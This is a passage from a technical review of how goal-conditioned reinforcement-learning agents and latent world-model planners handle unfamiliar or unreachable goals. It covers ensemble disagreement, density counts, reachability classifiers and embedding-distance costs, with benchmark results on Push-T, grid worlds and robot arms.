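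The evaluator also helped Dyna, a method that trains its value function partly on imagined steps. The evaluator cancelled an update if the imagined next state had less than a 5% chance of being one step away. Zhao and colleagues added the same idea to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined sequences of internal states, but it brought almost no gain on Atari games. They suspect that 100,000 steps of training were too few for those internal states to settle, but they didn't run longer tests. The positive results all come from small grids, where the researchers could calculate the true distances.

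Zhao argues in the thesis that rejecting bad targets also reduces goal misgeneralization, but this can only help when the wrong goal is unreachable. The mouse that ran to the empty corner instead of the cheese was heading for a reachable place, so an accurate evaluator would have accepted that target.

A learned evaluator might also encode why a goal is impossible. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent with a network that predicts the agent's competence at each goal. In a two-dimensional plot of that network's embeddings of impossible goals, the goals grouped partly by the missing object. For instance, growing anything requires water, and many "grow" goals in scenes without water were close together. This is suggestive evidence at best, because two-dimensional plots can exaggerate such groups.

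### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

A cheaper warning is disagreement within an ensemble, which should be greatest where training data are scarce.

How much the networks disagree about an unfamiliar goal depends on how they extrapolate. Suppose the agent is at s = 5, the training goals lie between 0 and 3, and three networks all give the correct value of −2 at g = 3. If they continue in straight lines with slopes of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, their values for goal 50 are 40.3, 45 and 49.7. The true value is −45, so the spread gives some warning but greatly understates the error. If all three networks instead drift to the mean value from training, each outputs −3.5, and their disagreement is zero even though each is off by 41.5.

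*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) found a real case of confident agreement. It trained three prediction networks for the latent planner DINO-WM on the block-pushing task Push-T, and compared their disagreement with the error in the block's predicted position. In familiar conditions, one step ahead, disagreement was useful, with a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error. Given one prediction from the worst quarter and one from the rest, the worse prediction had the higher disagreement 80% of the time. But a planner relies on imagined sequences, and by the fifteenth step of such a sequence the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

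They then changed the world during a run. The table shows how much the error and the disagreement differed from those in the same run without the change.

| Change | Position error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×0.77 |
| Much higher friction | ×1.45 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block | ×11.2 | ×1.00 |

At first, the shove couldn't affect the networks' disagreement because they hadn't yet received an image of it. Two steps later they had, and disagreement fell to 0.74 times its baseline. A disagreement threshold that gave 5% false alarms under normal conditions flagged only 2% of the runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

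To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames in the input with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the original DINO-WM network's error by less than 3%. The network was making almost no use of the block's past motion, although it needed that information to predict how the block would slide. During training, the floor had always been the same and the block had moved only when pushed, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Every network in the ensemble had the same flaw, so Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. They tested only one task, and their own networks had about 5% of the original's training, but the frame experiment gave the same result on the original network.

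These tests changed the world rather than the goal, but they suggest that disagreement can help detect unfamiliar goals, though not unreachable ones. Disagreement rose for unfamiliar inputs, and a strange goal picture is such an input. But it failed as a signal of how the world responds to the robot's actions, which is what determines whether the robot can reach the goal.

Value networks can also disagree strongly about unreachable goals, but this disagreement doesn't identify the goals as unreachable. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that explore by choosing their own goals. One method, AdaGoal, picks the goal on which its value networks disagree most. In two grid worlds with unreachable areas, it kept choosing unreachable goals throughout training. The networks soon agree about a reachable goal once the agent visits it, but they keep disagreeing about an unreachable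 goal until every network has learned from enough failures that it can't be reached. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing such detectors, accordingly treats disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not a complete measure of abnormality.

### Counting similar states

Density scores measure familiarity more directly. In SUN, the agent rescales all features to a common range and counts how many other stored states lie within a fixed radius of each stored state. It updates these counts whenever it adds a state, so looking one up takes almost no time.

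A count can't show whether the agent can reach a goal. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues illustrate this with two sealed rooms. The agent starts each episode in one of them, usually the first, so it has visited the second room less. If it then looks for the rarest goal while in the first room, it picks a place on the other side of the wall. An agent that looks for the most reachable goal picks the spot where it already is. SUN combines the two:

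score(g) = V(s, g) / n(g)

Here n(g) is the count, and V(s, g) is the value when reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With exact values, an unreachable goal scores 0 however rare it is. With learned values, the agent still picked some unreachable goals, but only about one-eighth as many as when it used the counts alone. On a summary measure of how much of the space the agents covered during training, SUN scored 0.86, AdaGoal 0.79 and random exploration 0.40.

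The tests used goals with two to eight coordinates. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues acknowledge that counting works poorly with images, because almost every image is unique and so all counts are nearly the same. Another option is to train a network to compress and reconstruct familiar images, and to treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. However, *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that a powerful network can also reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

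### Reading reachability from values

SUN's value has a useful mathematical property. If T is the number of steps to the goal, V is the average of γᵀ, which gives

P(T ≤ n) ≥ V − γⁿ⁺¹

With γ = 0.99 and V = 0.6, the agent has at least a 47% chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps. A low value is harder to interpret. V = 0.01 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive after about 460 steps, or that it has a 1% chance of arriving almost immediately and otherwise never will. The 47% bound assumes that V is the true value, so if the agent overestimates V, its actual chance of arriving may be lower.

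Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, trained a classifier to turn values into a reachability score c between 0 and 1. The difficulty is that an offline dataset contains proof that some pairs are reachable but no proof that any pair is not. They therefore used relabeled pairs as positive examples and pairs with random goals as unlabeled ones. In its standard form, this kind of training minimizes

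η · E₊[ −log c ] + max( 0, Eᵤ[ −log(1 − c) ] − η · E₊[ −log(1 − c) ] )

where E₊ is an average over the positive pairs and Eᵤ over the unlabeled ones. The first part raises the scores of known reachable pairs. The second treats the unlabeled pairs as unreachable, then subtracts the share of the loss that comes from reachable pairs hidden among them. Yang and Pajarinen set η to 0.5, which assumes that half of the random pairs are reachable. In a world with many locked doors, that would be too generous.

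The classifier's only input is Q(s, a, g), so it ranks goals exactly as Q does. If Q's value for a goal behind a wall implies that the goal is five steps away, the classifier accepts it. It can barely separate a very distant goal from an impossible one, because discounting makes their values almost equal. Yang and Pajarinen recognize that the method depends on reliable Q estimates, and they deliberately tolerate false positives to avoid rejecting reachable goals.

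They use the score to choose training goals, not to refuse any. Each goal's weight is proportional to exp(c), which lies between 1 and 2.72, so an unreachable goal keeps at least 37% of the weight of a clearly reachable one. Even this mild preference helped TD3BC, an offline method that combines Q-learning with imitation. When half of the data came from an expert, its score for turning a block in a robotic hand rose from 32.8 to 49.4, and its score for pushing rose from 28.2 to 34.2. When only a tenth came from an expert, the pushing score rose from 4.6 to 28.3, but the block score didn't improve. These results show that the agent trained on better goals, but they don't measure how often the classifier was right. The closest thing to a direct check is a map of a small maze, where the classifier gave low weights to an unreachable corner. A rival method based on density ratios gave high weights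 to some unreachable places and low weights to reachable ones in the middle.

An agent can also use the value during an attempt to detect that its goal may have become unreachable. In a deterministic world, the true value never falls while the agent follows a good route to its goal. SUN therefore drops a goal as soon as its value is lower than when the agent chose it. This helped in a grid world with a trap, where a goal can become unreachable partway through an episode. But the check would fail if the value function wrongly assigned high values to states that a wall separates from the goal. The value would rise as the agent approached the wall and stay above its starting level once the agent was stuck there, so SUN would not drop the goal.

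### The cost of refusing

If an attempt would have failed, refusing it saves time and perhaps damage. If it would have succeeded, refusing it throws the success away. Suppose a success is worth b, a failed attempt costs c, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Trying is worthwhile if

c / b < p / (1 − p)

A filter that rejects every goal outside the training region would reject goals that an agent almost always reaches as well as goals it almost never reaches. In Yang and colleagues' 2023 tests on such goals, WGCSL reached 98% of the points on the side of the table where it had never trained. Refusing those goals would make sense only if a failure did more than 49 times as much harm as a success did good. That threshold drops to 0.92 times for pushing a box on the untrained side, where WGCSL succeeded 48% of the time, and to 0.08 times for sliding a puck to far targets, where IQL+HER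 succeeded 7% of the time.

A better filter would estimate p, as Zhao and colleagues' evaluator does for the current policy. But the evaluator is also a neural network, so its estimate for a goal unlike any in its training data is an extrapolation too. Training on the generator's proposals prepares it for the goals that the planner will consider, but not for arbitrary goals from a user.

The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on who chose the goal. A planner that rejects one of its own subgoals can generate another or explore for a while, so a mistake usually does little harm. But Zhao and colleagues point out that wrongly rejecting a feasible subgoal can push the planner towards a riskier one. When a user has chosen the goal, the agent can't substitute another, so a wrong refusal means the task doesn't get done.

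Uncertainty can sometimes help an agent decide where to look for a goal. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that has to find a fridge outside its field of view. A model that predicts a single future tends to place the fridge where it stood in the training data. Their model samples several possible futures for each sequence of actions, and the planner favors the sequences whose futures differ most, because the hidden goal is most likely to be where the predictions disagree. This improved success by up to 22% over LeWM in tasks where the robot could see only part of the scene. The uncertainty here comes from a missing view, which the robot can get by turning around, so rejecting every uncertain prediction would prevent it from finding the fridge.

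## What do these results predict for planners that use goal embeddings?

A latent planner searches for actions at each decision instead of relying on a policy network, which could have learned to ignore its goal. This removes some of the ways a goal-conditioned policy can fail on an unfamiliar goal, but other failures remain in different parts of the system.

### How a latent planner chooses actions

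The planner uses two trained networks, an encoder and a predictor of the next state's embedding. To choose actions, the planner:

1. Encodes the current picture as z and the goal picture as e.
2. Draws several hundred random action sequences.
3. Runs the predictor through each sequence to get a final embedding ẑ.
4. Gives each sequence the cost ‖ẑ − e‖², the squared distance between its predicted outcome and the goal.
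5. Draws new sequences similar to the cheapest ones, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. Executes the resulting sequence, or the first part of it, and plans again from the new state.

Most researchers run this search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In Maes and colleagues' tests on the block-pushing task Push-T, CEM draws 300 sequences, keeps the 30 that score best, and repeats this 30 times. Each sequence covers 25 environment steps. The agent executes all 25 steps before it plans again, so it plans only twice within the 50-step limit.

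DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of general images, as its encoder and trains only the predictor. LeWM and PLDM train both the encoder and the predictor on recordings of the task.

The predictor doesn't take a goal as input and learns from short pieces of trajectories, so it doesn't need examples that pair each state with each goal. A new goal affects planning only through its embedding e. The planner can go wrong if the encoder maps the goal to the wrong embedding, if the predictor is inaccurate for states on the way to the goal, or if the distance ranks the outcomes badly. CEM can also miss a good action sequence, but that happens with familiar goals too.

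### Where an unfamiliar goal embedding leads

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and every state the agent can reach has an embedding of the form (x, 0). The encoder has never trained on anything like the goal picture, and it places the goal at (3, 4). An outcome at (x, 0) then has the cost

(x − 3)² + 4² = (x − 3)² + 16

The 16 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. The planner takes the agent to x = 3 and stops there, at a distance of 4 from the goal embedding. In effect, it pursues the part of the goal that reachable states can match.

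This may be the right behaviour. Suppose x encodes the robot's position and the other coordinate encodes the colour of the floor. A robot on a grey floor will then still go to the correct spot when its goal image shows a blue floor.

The same holds in more dimensions if the reachable embeddings fill a flat subspace. With p as the point in that subspace nearest to the goal embedding,

‖ẑ − e‖² = ‖ẑ − p‖² + ‖p − e‖²

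The last term is again a constant, and the planner steers towards p.

The agent reaches the right spot only if the encoder gets x right. If the encoder places the goal at (7, 4), the agent goes to x = 7, and the remaining cost is 16, as before. If it places the goal at (7, 0), the cost falls to 0 at the wrong spot, so checking the remaining distance would not detect the error. If the reachable states end at x = 2, the agent stops there on its way to (3, 4), with a cost of 17.

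An impossible goal also has a nearest reachable embedding. Suppose the robot in the building with the key is holding the key, and its goal is a picture of itself on the same spot without the key. Its current state is probably the closest match, so it would stay put and keep planning until its time ran out. Some planners add a separate feasibility evaluator because no cost value indicates that a goal is impossible.

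Embeddings of real states usually lie on a curved surface, and the route to the nearest point may first lead away from it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can then get stuck even if its predictions are exact and its search always finds the cheapest sequence. In their example, the states lie on the curve (s, s²), the goal is at s = 2, and a single plan can raise s by at most 0.625. The cost is

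(s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1.5 this is 15.3. Moving as far forward as one plan allows, to s = −0.875, raises it to 18.7. Every smaller step forward also raises it, so doing nothing minimizes it, and the agent never moves.

### One goal state missing from training

*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest test of a new goal, because the experiment changed only whether one state occurred in the training data. The agent moved through four rooms on a 13-by-13 grid. Each recorded episode ended when the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 transitions started there. Positions read out of the embeddings were off by about 0.005 cells for every other state and by 10.5 cells for the goal, and the planner never reached the goal.

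After the data-collecting policy was allowed to walk through the goal, success rose from 0% to 100% in every run. Prediction error, the accuracy of longer simulations and position readings for familiar states didn't change. All of these had looked perfect even when the planner failed every time, because none of them involved the missing goal state.

By the classification used earlier, this was the mildest kind of new goal, a reachable cell right next to known ones. But the encoder received the grid as a list of zeros and ones, one for each cell and type of object. This input doesn't show which cells are neighbours, and an entry that is always 0 during training produces no gradient for the weights attached to it. That would explain an error almost as wide as the grid, although Li, Fei and colleagues don't test it. An encoder that receives coordinates, or one that has learned from many pictures,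 might place a missing state much better.

The result is consistent with the encoder misplacing x. The researchers report success rates but not paths, so we can't tell whether the agent went straight to a wrong cell or wandered.

### Goals from unfamiliar behaviour

Other tests use goals that differ from the training data in more ways. The planners in the next table learned Push-T from expert trajectories. Maes and colleagues tested them on starts and goals 25 steps apart, taken from either expert or random trajectories.

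| Planner | Expert trajectories (%) | Random trajectories (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94 | 50.8 | 54% |
| PLDM | 78 | 50.8 | 65% |
| DINO-WM | 92 | 20.0 | 22% |

These results are from May 2026. DINO-WM's 20% is higher than the 12% that Maes and colleagues reported in February, but the difference may be chance, since it amounts to four of the 50 episodes in each test.

Distance probably does not explain the drop, because an agent moving randomly for 25 steps rarely gets farther than an expert does. But the start and the goal shifted together, so the planner may have failed either because the encoder misplaced the goal or because the predictor had never learned what happens in the awkward positions where random behaviour leaves the block.

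The size of DINO-WM's drop suggests that its predictor contributes more to the drop than its encoder does. The encoder didn't train on Push-T at all, so images from expert trajectories are as new to it as images from random ones, but the predictor did train on expert trajectories.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction errors explain failures, though only for LeWM and PLDM. They ran 256 episodes in each of four conditions: expert training data, held-out expert data, random trajectories, and random trajectories with changed colours, shapes and sizes. Average error rose from each condition to the next, but within a condition, successful and failed episodes had largely the same range of errors. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, rather than the size of the prediction error.

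That conclusion is slightly too strong. The prediction error is an average over the whole embedding, and a planner may depend on only a small part of it. A predictor could be accurate on average and still be wrong about the block's angle. The overlap still shows that average prediction error is a poor way to tell which plans will work.

### Rarer episodes

Fang and colleagues used the novelty score described earlier to compare common and rare episodes of the same task. Every goal was 50 steps ahead of its start. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five sets of 200 episodes. ATLAS is their version of LeWM with a changed training objective.

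| Planner | Push-T, common | Push-T, rare | Two rooms, common | Two rooms, rare | Robot arm and cube, common | Robot arm and cube, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 48.2 | 42.0 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 40.4 |
| ATLAS | 54.0 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 43.0 |
| PLDM | 28.8 | 24.2 | 85.6 | 72.4 | 53.8 | 36.2 |
| DINO-WM | 51.0 | 34.4 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 59.4 | 41.6 |

LeWM's score dropped 34 points on rare episodes in the two rooms, but only 6 on Push-T. DINO-WM's score didn't drop in the two rooms, so the rare episodes there weren't too hard for every planner. On Push-T, it dropped more than any other planner's. A pretrained encoder evidently helps a planner find its way between rooms, but it can't provide knowledge of how a block moves when pushed.

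These differences are small compared with the effect of distance. Liu, Fang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which LeWM's success rate on Push-T fell from 94.0% for goals 25 steps ahead to 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75. Researchers who don't control for distance could easily mistake its effect for that of an unfamiliar goal.

Testing on rare cases is also weaker than testing on a withheld region. The score covers the whole path, so starts and goals became unfamiliar together here too.

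Fang and colleagues then tested whether a planner could detect when its inputs were unfamiliar. For each episode, they measured how far the embeddings in the last three steps lay from those of training pictures. They scored how well this distance predicts failure as the chance that a failed episode has a larger distance than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Push-T, features from inside LeWM's encoder scored 0.76, while the final embedding, which the planner uses, scored 0.44. The encoder's last layers had lost information about unfamiliarity that was present in its earlier features.

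ATLAS trains the final embedding to preserve the relative distances between states in those earlier features, which raised the score to 0.75. A second component of the new objective keeps the overall distribution of the embeddings close to a bell curve. In the two rooms, either component alone raised success from 58% to over 71%, and both together reached 74%. The planning may therefore have improved for reasons other than better sensitivity to unfamiliar states.

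Even a score of 0.75 is of limited use as a warning. It is based on the states the agent was in during the final steps of an episode, when it may already be stuck in an unusual place. To refuse a goal, a planner would need a reliable signal from the goal image before the agent sets off.

### New layouts, new shapes and robot arms

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on room layouts and block shapes that were new to them. Each planner received only a picture of the goal. The table shows success rates in percent, each over 50 cases. V-JEPA 2.1 is an encoder trained on video, paired here with a predictor for planning.

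| Planner | Two rooms, known layout | Two rooms, new layouts | Maze, known layout | Maze, new layouts | Push-T | Pushing new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 50 | 82 | 100 | 86 | 74 | 28 |
| LeWM | 80 | 52 | 98 | 88 | 88 | 30 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 50 | 50 | 94 | 86 | 58 | 46 |
| Slot-JEPA | 100 | 90 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 58 |

Every planner's success rate fell slightly in mazes with new layouts. With new block shapes, LeWM's fell by 58 points and Slot-JEPA's by 34. Goal-conditioned policies showed the same split between free movement and contact. DINO-WM did better on new two-room layouts than on the known one, so the new layouts weren't simply a harder version of the same test. All of these tests changed the start, the goal and the world at once, so they test the whole system.

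Slot-JEPA changes the distance as well as the embedding. A planner such as DINO-WM cuts each picture into patches and compares each patch of the predicted picture with the same patch of the goal. If a block fills one patch in a row of ten and the goal has it in patch 9, predictions with the block in patch 2 and in patch 7 both differ from the goal in two patches. The distance doesn't fall until the block reaches patch 9. Real encoders are less extreme, because the features of a patch also reflect its surroundings, but the distance can still be nearly flat far from the goal.

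Slot-JEPA instead divides the picture into a few regions that roughly follow objects and measures how far each region would have to move to match the goal. With squared distances, this movement cost is 49 for patch 2 and 4 for patch 7. When Wen and colleagues removed the movement cost, success fell from 90% to 78% on new two-room layouts and from 58% to 50% on new shapes. In the flat worlds, however, the movement cost also accounts for obstacle positions, which may explain part of the advantage in new layouts.

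Researchers have also applied latent planning to robot arms, for example with V-JEPA 2, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2.1. Wen and colleagues compared planners on 108 arm tasks in scenes new to the predictor, with one or two goal pictures per task.

| Planner | Reach | Pick up | Rotate | Place | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 13 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 35.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with Slot-JEPA's predictor | 16 of 18 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 58.3% |
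| Slot-JEPA | 18 of 18 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 86.1% |

The two V-JEPA 2.1 planners received the target's true position until the hand was within 30 cm of it, because their own cost function gave too little guidance from farther away.

A better predictor accounts for part of the improvement. To test the encoder and distance measure without the predictor, the researchers computed the cost from actual camera images and compared it with the hand's true distance from its goal. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1, depending on the camera, and between 0.79 and 0.89 for Slot-JEPA. So V-JEPA 2.1's cost was a weak guide even without the predictor. These tests have no matching set of familiar goals, so we can't tell how much success the planners lost because the goals were new.

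### When the distance misleads the planner

The cost function can also fail when the goal is familiar and the encoder represents it well. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied LeWM in the two-room world with distant goals. The agent's position could be computed almost perfectly from the embedding with a linear formula, yet the planner reached only 1.7% of its goals. It reached 94.2% when the researchers changed the cost to the distance between decoded positions, without changing either network.

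They traced the problem to how little of the cost depends on the agent's position, only 0.5–0.7%. If the total cost is 1,000, position accounts for about 6, so a 1% change in the rest, about 10, is enough to outweigh it. Planning with only the position-related part raised success to 90.8%, while planning with the rest left it at 1.7%.

This makes the projection example less reassuring. There, the irrelevant part of the goal did not affect the planner's choice because no reachable state could match it. In a real embedding, reachable states also vary in ways unrelated to the task. If a new goal picture differs from the training pictures in those ways, the planner may favor states that resemble the picture over states in the right place.

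*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured how embedding distance grows with true distance in a reproduction of LeWM. Embedding distance averaged 15.9 for states less than 20 units apart. It rose to 20.0 at 60–80 units and 20.7 at 100–120, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. From far away, an agent can therefore reduce its embedding distance to the goal by moving away from it. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. These results also weaken the case for using the remaining embedding distance as an alarm, since it is similar near the goal and far from it.

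Singh replaced the cost with a small network that estimates how many steps apart two states are, trained on pairs of frames from the same recording. Success on goals 100 steps ahead rose from 26% to 98%. For pairs of states at the same straight-line distance, the network's cost was 24% higher when a wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4% lower.

A learned cost network is a goal-conditioned value function with its sign reversed, so it brings back the risk of overrated goals. Singh found a sign of this with the weights that LeWM's creators released, whose predictor is less accurate. A cost network trained on embeddings of real frames made 74% larger errors on predicted embeddings than on real ones. Training on both kinds nearly removed that gap but raised planning success only from 14% to 34%, while planning with the distance between decoded positions reached 70%. An unfamiliar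 goal could likewise give a learned cost network inputs unlike its training data. Singh's evidence comes from one world and one training run per model.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses what it calls latent shortcuts, outcomes that lie close to the goal in the embedding but from which the agent can't reach the goal within its time limit. They resemble the false shortcuts in graph search. The remedy is a network R that estimates whether one state can reach another within a given number of steps. R is trained on pairs of states from the same trajectory, with step limits that are long enough and limits that are too short, so it has to take the limit into account. The planner then multiplies its usual cost by 1 − λR, where λ sets the weight of the estimate.

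This method raised LeWM's success rate from 52.8% to 83.6% on a task with a wall between the agent and its goal. Training treats states from different trajectories as unreachable from each other. This is sometimes false and could make the planner underrate routes that weren't recorded. A low R only removes the discount, so the planner still attempts every goal, including impossible ones.

Liu, Fang and colleagues keep the planner's cost function but change its target. Their method searches the recordings for a stretch that starts near the current state and ends near the goal, then aims for the state five steps into that stretch. Over four tasks with distant goals, average success rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On Push-T, 100 of the 125 failures when targeting the final goal were stalls, and all 89 successes when targeting the nearer state involved moving temporarily away from the goal. If the goal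 is outside the recorded region, though, the closest match would be a route to some familiar place, and the agent could end up there, much like a policy that travels to the wrong goal.

### Do planners generalize better than policies?

The best argument for planners is that their predictor learns what each action does, which is useful for every goal. A policy has to learn which action suits each pair of state and goal, and relabeling covers a tiny fraction of those pairs. Sobal and colleagues' results support this argument, since PLDM was the only one of their six methods that succeeded reliably in new mazes.

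A planner should also be less prone to habits that ignore the goal. Its cost includes the goal embedding regardless of the training data, so different embeddings give different costs. The nearest equivalent failure in a planner is a predictor that ignores actions. Li, Fei and colleagues observed this when they added moving dots that the agent couldn't control. With 30 dots, the predicted outcomes of different actions became almost identical, and an ordinary planner's success rate fell to 57%. Planners that predicted the action's effect separately stayed above 90%.

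A search for the lowest-cost action sequence also finds sequences whose cost looks too low because the predictor is wrong about them. Maes and colleagues suspect that this happens in TD-MPC2, which combines planning with a learned policy and value function. TD-MPC2 solved only 12% of Push-T tasks when trained on a fixed dataset, and its trajectories soon left the region that the data covered.

Direct comparisons between policies and planners give mixed results, even on familiar goals. In Maes and colleagues' tests, a policy trained by imitation succeeded on 75% of Push-T tasks, below all three planners in the first table of results. On the cube task it reached 84%, ahead of LeWM at 72% and PLDM at 62%, and close to DINO-WM's 86%. For distant goals in the two-room world, Li, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 84.67% for a goal-conditioned policy and 7.00% for LeWM with its usual cost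 function. The same planner reached 96.67% with a learned cost function, so the choice of cost function can determine whether planning beats a policy.

A fair test with unfamiliar goals would train a policy and a planner on the same data, withhold one region of goals, and start every attempt from a familiar state. Researchers could then replace one part of the planner at a time, using the goal's true position instead of its embedding, the simulator instead of the predictor, or the true path length as the cost. If a change restored success, the part it replaced would be the one that had failed. Li, Wang and colleagues, and Singh made the last kind of change, to the cost, and it solved most of the problem for familiar goals.

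### Which earlier findings should carry over

The table applies the earlier findings on policies and value functions to planners that use the embedding distance as their cost.

| Earlier finding | Expected in a latent planner? | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill carries over to new goals only in part | Yes | The predictor can reuse what it learned about actions, but the encoder has to place the goal correctly | Success fell on random trajectories, rare episodes and new block shapes, where starts and goals shifted together. The missing-goal test changed the training data for one state only |
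| Contact tasks suffer more than free movement | Yes | Small errors in a prediction can decide whether a push or grasp works | New block shapes cost more than new mazes. Planners in the *AnyGoal* tests showed the same split |
| A goal's value is too high by the same amount in every state | Yes, but harmless for a fixed goal | A constant error in the cost doesn't change which actions are cheapest | Follows from the formula. It could still mislead a planner that chooses between goals |
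| Some states wrongly look close to the goal | Yes | Embedding distance takes no account of walls or time limits | Tested with distant but familiar goals, where a different cost often solved the problem |
| Habitual routines that ignore the goal | Less often | The cost always includes the goal embedding | No direct test found |
| Travel to a familiar but wrong place | Yes | The encoder may place a new goal among familiar states | The missing-goal result fits, but it includes no paths |
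| Stopping short | Yes | The nearest reachable embedding may lie short of the goal | Planners stalled on distant familiar goals. No direct test found for unfamiliar ones |
| Weak warnings of failure | Yes | The final embedding can lose signs of unfamiliarity, and the networks in an ensemble can share an error | Tested for unfamiliar states and changed physics. No direct test found for the goal picture alone |
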